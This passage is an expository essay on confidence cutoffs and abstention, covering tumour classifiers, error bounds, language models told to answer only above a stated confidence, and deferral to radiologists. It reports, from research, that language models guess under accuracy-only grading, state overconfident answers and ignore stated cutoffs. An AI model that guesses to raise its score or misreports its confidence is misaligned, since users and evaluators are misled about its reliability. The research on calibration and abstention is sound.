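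This helps only with groups that someone has thought to include and that can be identified from the input. The 0.81 could be an average of 0.95 for one kind of treated tumour and 0.67 for another. Dividing the groups further makes the figure more specific to the individual patient, but leaves fewer past cases to base it on.

Sill and colleagues do report results by subclass. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of other tumours correctly excluded, was above 0.75 for every subclass and above 0.9 for 175 of the 184. With so many subclasses, a classifier can easily exclude nearly all the other tumours, so a balanced accuracy of 0.75 could mean that it finds only about half of a subclass's members. These figures also measure how often the classifier recognises tumours whose subclass is already known, while a pathologist looking at a score needs to know how often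 such a score is right. Most of the errors were between closely related subclasses, which supports the decision to put the cutoff at the family level.

### How many clean cases are enough

Any measured error rate comes from a limited sample. Suppose a hospital checks 100 accepted answers and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^100. This equals 5% when r is about 0.03, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 checked answers with no mistakes, or 473 with one.

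This is a serious obstacle for rare tumours. Sill and colleagues estimate that finding ten new cases of a typical rare subclass would take 2.9 years, even at their projected 1,236 cases a month. Bounding the error rate at 10% requires 29 cases with no errors, which would take more than eight years at that pace. A bound of 1% would take about 87 years. To claim that a rare label is at least 90% likely to be right, a hospital must therefore use evidence from more common tumours and assume that the rare one behaves like them.

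Choosing the cutoff from the same sample creates a further problem, because if the hospital tries many cutoffs, the best record among them may be partly luck. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv solved this in 2017 in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method takes a trained classifier, a set of labelled cases that it hasn't trained on, a tolerable error rate and a permitted chance of failure, such as 5%. It searches for a low cutoff whose upper bound on selective risk is within the tolerable rate, and it accounts for the search by dividing the 5% among the cutoffs it tries. With 1,000 cases, the search takes about ten steps, so each bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence. This raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 528. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier answered almost 60% of the cases, with a guarantee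 at 99.9% confidence that the right label was missing from its top five guesses in at most 2% of the cases it answered.

Later methods extend the idea to other kinds of error. *Learn then Test*, published by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2021, tests the hypothesis that each candidate setting's error rate is too high, and keeps the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. Conformal risk control, a newer method from some of the same researchers, limits the average loss across the samples a hospital might have drawn. This guarantee is weaker because the hospital has only one sample, which may be unrepresentative.

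A hospital that believes its error rate is at most 3% may well know the rate closely enough to use it as a reason, even though there was a 5% chance of being misled. A lottery ticket-holder doesn't know that she will lose, though her odds of being right are much better, because her belief doesn't depend on the facts in the way the hospital's does. If the error rate had been 4%, the chance of 100 clean cases would have been under 2%, so the hospital would most probably have found a mistake and not formed the belief. And if the true rate is 1%, it could not easily have been above 3%, so the belief is also safe.

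But the guarantee on selective risk applies to the accepted cases as a whole. Suppose 80% of them score near 1 and are wrong 0.5% of the time, while the other 20% score just over 0.9 and are wrong 12% of the time. The selective risk is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 2.8%, within a limit of 3%. Yet each answer in the second group has only a 0.88 probability of being right, which is below the hospital's own cutoff of 0.9. The guarantee can therefore hold even when a fifth of the accepted cases should have been rejected.

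### When the new samples are different

These guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same population as the test sample, or a similar one. Suppose a hospital has established an error rate of 3% on tumours, and inflamed tissue later makes up a tenth of its accepted samples. If the classifier gives all of this tissue a tumour label, the error rate rises to 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% = 12.7%, even if no confidence score drops.

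*Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* tested the Heidelberg classifier and an American one on 96 children's samples, 11 of which were brain lesions but not tumours. Both classifiers occasionally gave such lesions a high-confidence label. The reference set does include normal and reactive tissue, but the scores must add up to 1 over a fixed list of classes, which leaves little room for a "none of these" result.

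Philosophers would recognise this as a failure of safety. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a tumour with a score of 0.94, but the sample could easily have been an inflamed lesion that got the same label and score. The pathologist may be confident in the label, but like the woman who looked at the stopped clock, she doesn't know that it is right, because she would have accepted a false answer just as readily.

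An answer can even become unsafe before any error occurs. Sill and colleagues say that each new version of the measuring chip requires considerable work on the software. If a laboratory could easily have changed chips last week without doing that work, its correct answers this week are less safe than its record suggests. Only testing can show which changes are harmless. The study of 96 children found no significant effect from the chip version or whether the tissue was frozen or preserved in wax, so a pathologist in a similar setting has less reason to worry about either.

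The sarcoma results are a more encouraging example of changed data. The validation study accepted only samples that were at least 40% tumour. The later clinical study didn't systematically check tumour content, and it mixed samples taken before and after radiotherapy and preserved in different ways. Coverage was 75% in the first publication and 40% in the later study, but agreement with diagnoses made by microscope did not fall. The studies had different patients, so the cause is uncertain, but the cutoff seems to have made the classifier reject less suitable samples instead of misclassifying them. A hospital can watch for a drop in coverage without knowing any correct diagnoses, because coverage, unlike selective risk, can be calculated from the scores alone.

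The cutoff probably worked for the sarcomas and failed for the lesions because they pose different problems. Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, distinguishes *ambiguity*, where an input fits several answers, from *outliers*, which are inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may split its score for a poor tumour sample among several classes, so that no class reaches the cutoff. An outlier may still get a high score because it resembles one class more than the others, even if it resembles none of them closely. To catch outliers, the system needs a separate check of how similar the input is to the training data, which it can run before considering any answer. In Schuster's example, a classifier of dog breeds should decline to classify a picture of a cat, even if the cat looks like a husky.

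### Has the classifier suspended judgment?

A person who can't tell whether a tumour is an ependymoma may suspend judgment, which means taking a neutral attitude to that question. Schuster argues that a classifier with an added cutoff does not suspend judgment. It first picks an answer, say "ependymoma", exactly as it would without a reject option. A second component then checks whether that answer is certain enough. A rejection therefore concerns only the certainty of the answer, and the system has already answered the question about the tumour.

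She thinks that "merged" systems, which learn to answer and abstain at the same time and treat abstaining as one possible response to the original question, do better. During training, a wrong answer might have a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and abstaining 0.2, so the system learns from the penalties which inputs to abstain on.

It is hard to see why this should matter so much when the two designs can behave identically. As Schuster notes, the best policy under those penalties is Chow's rule, so a perfectly trained merged system would reject the same inputs as a perfect classifier with a cutoff of 0.8. Schuster could reply that how an output comes about matters in people too, since a writer whose editor deletes a claim has not suspended judgment about it.

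The comparison with the writer doesn't quite fit the Heidelberg classifier, because she believes her claim and the random forest only produces a list of scores. If Williamson is right that a credence is not an outright belief, a score of 0.72 for ependymoma is not a judgment that the tumour is an ependymoma. On that view, the classifier gives an answer only when a score reaches 0.9, so rejecting a lower score doesn't overrule an answer.

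Schuster also argues that abstentions are easier to explain in merged systems. In an experiment she describes, researchers gave a tenth of the training images random labels and put a smudge on each of them. The system learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map identified the smudge as the cause. With an added cutoff, the only explanation is usually that the score was too low. The fuller explanation is a real advantage, but the example also shows that learned abstention can go wrong, because the system may abstain on a smudged photograph of a husky that is easy to recognise, just because smudged images had unreliable *labels* in training.

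Some systems learn from examples that people have marked as cases for abstention. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) presents a model that answers YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"), trained partly on examples labeled TBD. Schuster doubts that this is full suspension, since abstaining has become one more answer to get right or wrong. The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases and did worst on TBD. The design also allows an ordinary cutoff, so a TBD can mean either that the case resembled those people had marked for deferral or that no answer scored high enough. Allahyar and colleagues tie abstention more closely to what the model itself can do. For knowledge questions, they include "I don't know" among the answers and train their model to choose it where an earlier version of the model had low confidence.

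The pathologist mainly needs the system to abstain on the right cases, and neither design ensures that. A merged system learns from its training data when to abstain, so a change in the data can cause mistakes about when to abstain as easily as mistakes in its answers.

### Asking for a warrant instead of a score

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a different test for abstaining. When the stakes are high, an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined", however high its confidence. A certificate might combine documents that support the claim with a record of the computation that others can check. It may also include calibrated probabilities, but these aren't enough to justify a verdict by themselves. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held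 that a mathematical statement may be asserted only by someone who has a construction that proves it.

Under this proposal, a score of 0.93, or even 0.999, would not be enough for the system to return "this is an ependymoma". A hospital also could not adjust a setting to get fewer "Undetermined" results. Jülich argues that a system can always answer yes or no with a sound certificate only if it already has a method for settling every question in its declared scope. Without such a method, it will sometimes have to return "Undetermined".

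The proposal fits the knowledge norm of action in one way, since a certificate consists of facts that a person could give as her reasons. Such a certificate is easy to imagine for some brain tumours. Sill and colleagues mention that the same test can show a duplicated stretch of DNA that indicates a particular gene fusion, which a second test can confirm. A pathologist who can point to the fusion has a better reason for her diagnosis than one who has only a score.

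But the fusion is strong evidence only because it nearly always occurs with a certain kind of tumour, and "nearly always" is a frequency. Someone still has to decide how strong a certificate must be. Jülich accepts this, and wants the standard to be public and open to challenge. That would improve on a cutoff that people use because it is easy to remember, but the rules for certificates would still contain a cutoff. A certificate can also meet the standard when the claim is false, for instance if the laboratory mixed up two samples.

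The requirement also disadvantages patients whose tumours have no such marker. If the classifier is right about 97% of them and treatment can't wait, reporting "Undetermined" withholds a useful answer. Jülich could let the system report the 97% without stating outright that the tumour is an ependymoma. The surgeon would then have to act on a probability, and the error rate behind it would need its own certificate.

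## A language model told to answer only above a stated confidence

Ordinary software compares the tumour classifier's score with the cutoff, but a language model can be given its cutoff in words and must then make the comparison itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that test questions include an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then explains the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

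### The penalty that makes t the cutoff

If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score of answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining only above the cutoff. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) At t = 0.75, an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 0.7 chance has an expected score of −0.2. The rule is the one Terven and colleagues use, with every score divided by 1 − t.

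Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that guesses can outscore one that abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores about −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5, both worse than the zero they would have scored by always abstaining.

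The instruction needs to state the cutoff because whether a guess is worth making depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and a penalty applied only afterwards can't guide the model's choice. With the cutoff in the instruction, a single model can be the best at every cutoff, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. An examiner can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at several cutoffs, so the model needn't report its confidence as a number. Outside tests, though, people rarely give a model a confidence cutoff.

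The instruction refers to the model's confidence, but the calculation uses the probability that its answer is right. The two can differ, as they did for Ines, so an overconfident model can follow the instruction and still lose points.

### Which number is the model's confidence?

There are at least three ways to get a confidence figure from a language model, and they don't agree.

One measure of a model's confidence is token probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a question has four numbered options, researchers can read off the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" just before the model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this with a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The raw probabilities needed correcting, so the researchers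 divided the scores behind them by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which in a choice between two options turns 0.98 and 0.02 into about 0.72 and 0.28. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher corrected probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time.

It is odd to call 0.72 GPT-4o's own degree of confidence when the researchers chose the constant. But the corrected figure predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than the raw one did, so it may be closer to whatever the model uses. Token probability is harder to interpret when the model writes freely, because the probability of an answer is split among its possible wordings.

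Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and had it choose among ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These stated levels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected token probabilities did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

The last is consistency, which means asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers match. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer twice and then judge whether its own two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The published scores imply that this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%.

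How consistently a model repeats an answer across samples is useful to know, but it isn't obviously the model's credence in that answer. A model that answers "1947" in 80 samples out of 100 doesn't necessarily have a credence of 0.8 in 1947, because a person with that credence who always gave her best guess would answer "1947" every time. A model that has learned a common mistake will also repeat it very consistently.

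In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider whether any of these figures is a credence, and defend three claims. The first is that when scientists write that a model is 80% confident, they generally mean it literally, as a fact about the model. The second is that it is at least plausible that models have credences, though the evidence so far is inconclusive. The third is that even if models have credences, the methods for measuring them may not track them, in which case most such statements about a model's confidence are false.

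The low correlation between stated and token-based confidence supports the last of these claims. At least one of them must be a poor measure of the model's credence, if it has one, and nobody has an independent way to tell which. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that each captures only part of something richer. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they could partly predict both figures from the network's internal activity just before it answered, and adding one figure to that activity did little to improve predictions of the other. This makes it more plausible that there is an internal state for the figures to measure. But a state that yields different numbers depending on how it is measured is not much like a single degree of confidence. It might be closer to the imprecise credences that Elga thinks no perfectly rational person has.

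The cost rule works whether or not a language model has credences, but the question of whether a model's credence amounts to knowledge arises only if it has one. A reasonable test is whether some state of the model does what a credence does, which includes determining when the model holds back.

### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues tested this in four phases, using 1,000 questions. One was a multiple-choice question about who received an engineering award in 2010, and its options were the right man, two other scientists and "Golden Gate".

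In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options, and it was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded its confidence in this phase, before it could abstain. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

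GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would skip. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant material. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77, so it behaved somewhat as if it had a cutoff there.

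The cutoff was not very good. Right answers fell by 53% and wrong answers by 63%, so accuracy on the questions GPT-4o answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Software that answered only the 43% of questions with the highest corrected token probabilities should have done much better, given how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o seems to have made poor use of useful information about its own reliability. The misleading warning may be partly responsible, since it encouraged the model to look for trick questions.

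This correlation doesn't show that confidence causes abstention, so in the third phase the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. They computed the average difference in activity between 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a wide margin of confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with a narrow one. Then they added this difference to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, while Gemma worked through 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

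This large effect shows that the researchers found something inside the network that controls abstention, but it is less clear that they found confidence in the answer. They picked the 50 questions using a "margin", the probability of the best answer minus the probability of *abstaining*. A steering signal built from that margin might simply be a tendency to abstain, and strengthening that tendency would be expected to increase abstention. Kumaran and colleagues chose this method because a steering signal should come from the setting in which it will be used. A signal taken from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would have provided a cleaner test.

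Their analysis of how the steering works has the same problem. They attribute 67% of its effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining towards the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. But Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer. A shift in the gap between those probabilities is nearly the same thing as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain.

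In all four models analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although it predicted whether the answer was right less well than token probability did. In Gemma, after accounting for both confidence measures, the model's internal activity contained no further information about correctness that predicted abstention. So a model can abstain because its confidence is low, even if that low confidence is not due to its answer being wrong.

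The fourth phase gave the models an explicit cutoff, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model was told to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, give the answer if that likelihood was above the cutoff, and otherwise ask an all-knowing "oracle" for help. Asking the oracle is deferral, though the researchers count it as abstention. GPT-4o deferred more as the cutoff rose, and the cutoff and the model's earlier confidence had about equally strong effects.

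It did not apply the cutoff as written. According to the fitted model, ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o is as likely to answer as to defer when

cutoff = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. A model that followed the instruction would have the cutoff equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's break-even cutoff is about 46%. For it to be as likely as not to answer at a cutoff of 75%, it needs to be about 96% confident, and at a cutoff of 90% even complete confidence isn't enough.

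With four options, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 25%, so a model with coherent credences should never defer at a cutoff of 10%. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o deferred on 47% of questions at that cutoff. If the oracle's help is free and always right, the cost rule puts the cutoff at 1, and deferring every time is the best policy whatever the instruction says. That could justify GPT-4o's deferrals, but it would still not be following the stated cutoff.

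Among the other models, the weight on confidence was 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, where 1 would match the instruction. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, deferring on fewer than 5% of questions at cutoffs below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it defer every time at a cutoff of 100%. That was a fair way to study how confidence and cutoff combine once a model responds to the instruction, but the Gemma result can't show that models generally respond to it.

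### The same answers at 0.5 and 0.9

Moon's experiment tests whether models follow the cutoff. It uses 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four model families at three stages of training each. In the prompt, Moon told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and explained that abstaining would earn t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. This rewards abstaining instead of penalising mistakes, but the cutoff is the same. In half of the tests, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

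The table gives the percentage of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B are larger models that Moon tested separately.

| | No cutoff | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12, without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12, with the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Phi-4, with the line | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

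Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell slightly. It fell by 0.8 percentage points when the prompt included an extra line offering a phrase for abstaining, and by 5.5 points when it didn't. At a cutoff of 0.75, adding that line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, so the models responded far more to being offered the phrase than to the cutoff.

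A model can follow the instruction and still abstain at the same rate at both cutoffs. If its credence was below 0.5 for nearly every question, it should abstain on nearly all of them in both cases. Average abstention was also already at 93%, which left little room for it to rise. But Phi-4's rate had plenty of room and rose only three points. And without the extra line, the 12 models declined at one cutoff and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the worst model. No fixed set of credences can justify this. The higher cutoff might have made a model more confident, though that would be a strange effect for a warning to have.

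Moon also ran a test in which models didn't have to estimate their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer if the cutoff is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the cutoff) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two of the four families also relied heavily on their own opinion of the answer, which makes their results harder to interpret. Still, the low average suggests that better calibration wouldn't be enough to make models follow a cutoff. Ines, the clerk with the damaged parcel, could compare 0.92 with 0.9 once she had the figure, but on average the models made little use of the cutoff even when given the probability. Qwen3-14B did better on this test, scoring 0.46, but the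 table shows that this helped little when it had to judge its own answers.

These are small models, and the study was done by one independent researcher, who used another language model to grade most of the replies. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four much more capable models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On SimpleQA, these models abstained more as the stated cutoff rose, with one exception, but all four had negative scores at cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.9. A negative score at 0.75 means that less than 75% of the answers given were right.

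Kalai and colleagues diagnose overconfidence, which fits the scores. But the scores would also fit a model that estimated its chances correctly and didn't raise its standard for answering enough. Moon's test with a stated probability could separate the two explanations for these models too. The models' developers have since released newer ones, which may do better.

One remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, compare the confidence with the cutoff. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct. The probability the model gave to "yes" was converted into a calibrated figure using questions with known answers, and the software applied the cutoff to that figure. At a cutoff of 0.5, the system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right; at 0.75, it answered 17% and got 82% right; and at 0.9, it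 answered 4% and got 89% right. But its accuracy depends on the calibration. When Moon calibrated the figures on a set of trivia questions and used them on questions about less popular subjects, the system did worse at 0.75 than if it had always abstained.

### Is a right answer above the cutoff knowledge?

If the confidence cutoff works and the model gives a confident, correct answer, whether the model knows the answer depends partly on how one defines knowledge.

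A confident, correct answer can still be lucky, as a letter-counting example from Kalai and colleagues shows. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A related model, R1, spells the word out and counts, and reliably gets 1. If V3 had answered 1 on an eleventh trial, it would have been correct, but only R1 would have used a method suited to the question. An ability condition like Konek's would therefore credit R1 and not V3, whatever confidence each stated.

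A good confidence cutoff should make a model's answers sensitive, meaning that the model abstains when its answer would have been wrong. GPT-4o passes this test to the extent that the option to abstain removed 63% of its wrong answers, so it would probably have abstained when it was going to be wrong. However, it would quite probably also have abstained when it was going to be right.

Safety is the most demanding condition for a source like this, and it matters most to the person reading the answer. Even Duncan Pritchard's lenient version allows no errors in the closest situations, and asking the same question again is about as close as a situation can get. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. If a fourth had happened to be right, a reader who believed it would still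 not have known the date by Pritchard's standard, because she could very easily have been given a wrong one.

Language models in general are prone to errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model fresh from its initial training on text will give false answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appeared only once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, it should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Later training can reduce this, but the model can still state a birthday from a single obituary in exactly the same way as one from a thousand articles. Someone who believes whatever the model tells her is therefore using a method that could easily lead her to a false belief, even when the particular answer is well supported.

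The best reply is that a language model shouldn't be treated as one source, because its reliability varies by topic. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear often in their training text. Someone who asks for the capital of France and believes the answer is in no real danger of error, and it seems harsh to say she doesn't know it because she would also have believed a made-up birthday. Pritchard's condition applies to a particular belief formed by a particular method, so whether she meets it depends on how broadly one describes her method. The court faced the same choice with Elwood, whose case looked safe or unsafe depending on whether the other spectators counted. A reader who knows that models are good at capitals and bad at obscure birthdays, and trusts them accordingly, has a narrower and safer method than one who trusts them about everything.

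A gate could sort answers for a reader who can't, but one that checks whether two samples agree catches scattered guesses, such as guessed birthdays, better than common misconceptions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the gate passes an answer only if two samples agree. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over 40 dates, the samples agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on a wrong one 0.4% of the time, so about 99% of the answers that pass are right. If the wrong answers are all the same mistake, the samples agree on it 16% of the time, and only 69% of the answers that pass are right.

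So the cutoff alone doesn't determine whether she knows. Two gates may both let through answers that are right 95% of the time, but their remaining errors can have different causes. One gate's errors might require an unlikely coincidence between samples, which Pritchard could treat as distant enough to ignore. If the other's come from misconceptions that the model repeats whenever someone asks, the reader is at risk of error on every question of that type. Under Williamson's stricter version, she might not know in either case.

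The gate also has to keep working when the prompt's wording changes slightly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the stated cutoff. At 0.75, a cutoff it hadn't seen in training, it answered about 1% of questions. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question made it answer more than 93%. A user who added that line just to get a short reply would have switched off the gate without knowing it, because nothing in the answer would have revealed it.

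## Breast screening in which uncertain scans are left to radiologists

Kumaran and colleagues let their language models pass questions to an oracle that was always right. A radiologist is sometimes wrong and her time is expensive, so a hospital can't tell from a machine's confidence alone whether to ask her.

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram, a set of four X-ray images. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of both readers and at least one senior colleague decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 12 screening sites that added software called Vara MG to this routine.

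The software uses two models to score each scan from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). One is tuned to miss few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms. If the first model's score is below its cutoff, a "normal" tag appears next to the scan in the radiologist's worklist. If the second model's score is above its cutoff, the software prepares an alert, which appears only if the radiologist has judged the scan unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region, and she then keeps or changes her verdict. Nearly four in ten scans meet neither cutoff and get no tag or alert.

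This arrangement is called decision referral. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* had earlier used past scans to simulate a stronger form, in which the radiologist received only the scans that the software did not confidently classify as normal.

### Why one cutoff is not enough

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1. Let m be the probability that the machine is right about a case, h the probability that the human would be right, and c the cost of asking her. Letting the machine answer has an expected loss of 1 − m, and deferring has one of (1 − h) + c. So deferring is better when

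h − c > m.

If the machine has a 0.85 chance of being right, the human has a 0.95 chance and asking costs 0.05, deferring has an expected loss of 0.10 and the machine's answer has one of 0.15. The hospital should defer, even though 0.85 clears a cutoff of 0.80. If the machine's chance is 0.70 and the human's is 0.60, the hospital should not defer, although 0.70 falls short of the same cutoff. Asking would make things worse even if it were free. (A third option, such as a different kind of scan, might be better than either.)

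The machine's cutoff is therefore h − c, which is 0.90 in the first case and at most 0.60 in the second. A single cutoff works only if the human is about equally reliable on every case.

Screening needs a second cutoff for another reason, which is that "normal" and "suspicious" are different answers with different costs. Suppose that missing a cancer is a loss of 100, recalling a healthy woman is a loss of 1, and a reading costs 0.02. The radiologist finds 74% of cancers and recalls 1.5% of healthy women. If s is the probability of cancer given the software's score, the expected losses are:

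- 100s for passing the scan as normal without a reading
- 1 − s for recalling the woman without a reading
- 26s + 0.015(1 − s) + 0.02 for having the radiologist decide.

Deferring to the radiologist is best when s is between about 0.0005 and 0.036. Below that range, she would find too few cancers to justify her time, and above it, the risk that she will miss a cancer outweighs the harm of a needless recall. Without a radiologist, there would be a single cutoff at about 0.01.

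Vara MG's developers set its cutoffs without a calculation like this. They chose values that would tag about 60% of past scans "normal" and trigger an alert on about 1.5%. This is a reasonable way to control workload, but it ignores how well radiologists would read those scans.

### Estimating whether the radiologist will be right

To apply the deferral rule, a system needs an estimate of h for each case before deferring. As with calibration within groups, the estimate should reflect the radiologist's accuracy on similar cases, not just her overall accuracy. Suppose she is right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on scans that are difficult for the machine. A system that uses 95% for h will defer a difficult scan that the machine has an 85% chance of reading correctly, and the expected loss will be 0.25 instead of 0.15.

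The lower cutoff in the screening example also depends on what share of the cancers in the lowest-scoring scans the radiologist would find. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme found about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, but cancers in the lowest-scoring scans may be unusually hard to see. If the radiologist would find only 40% of them, her reading of those scans is worth less, and the lower cutoff rises from about 0.0005 to 0.0009.

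David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They included a human's decisions when training a model, so that it learned to hand over to the human the cases where the human did better, not simply those where it was unsure. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a method that much later work builds on. Each training case includes the correct answer and a human's answer. The network divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and an extra option, "defer". Training rewards it for putting weight on the correct answer and, whenever the human was right, on "defer" as well.

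With enough data and a flexible enough network, the machine's best answer gets a weight of m/(1 + h) and "defer" gets h/(1 + h). If asking the radiologist carries no penalty, the network then defers exactly when h is greater than m. For m = 0.85 and h = 0.95, the weights are about 0.44 and 0.49.

Dividing the weight on "defer" by 1 minus that weight gives h, the probability that the human is right, here 0.95. But Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick pointed out in 2022 that nothing keeps the result below 1 in a real network. A weight of 0.55 would make the human 122% likely to be right. They instead trained a separate yes-or-no estimate for each option, including one for whether the human will be right. An accurate probability matters if asking the human takes time or money, because the decision to defer then depends on how much better she is than the system, not just on whether she is better.

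Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2023 with CoDoC, which works with an existing classifier. It compares the classifier's past scores with clinicians' verdicts and the true outcomes to find the ranges of scores where the clinicians did better, and defers scans in those ranges to them. On records from British breast screening, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers and an arbiter, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. These figures assume that clinicians would have given the same verdicts if they had seen only the deferred scans, but they may read a scan differently when they know a machine was unsure about it.

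A hospital may also need separate estimates for different radiologists. Dharmesh Tailor and colleagues (2024) extended learning to defer so that it could handle people who were not in the training data, by giving the system a small sample of each new person's answers. In screening, even a large sample of scans contains few cancers. PRAIM had 547 combinations of readers and 2,881 detected cancers, or about five per combination, which is far too few to measure a detection rate. The cancers that readers missed may also not be found for years.

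### What happened in Germany and Sweden

PRAIM included 461,818 women screened at the 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the software. After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

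The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with it and then switched to their usual program for the others, which put too many easy scans in the software group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the tag and the combination of readers, and gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group. Several other analyses gave similar results, but none can fully replace random assignment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

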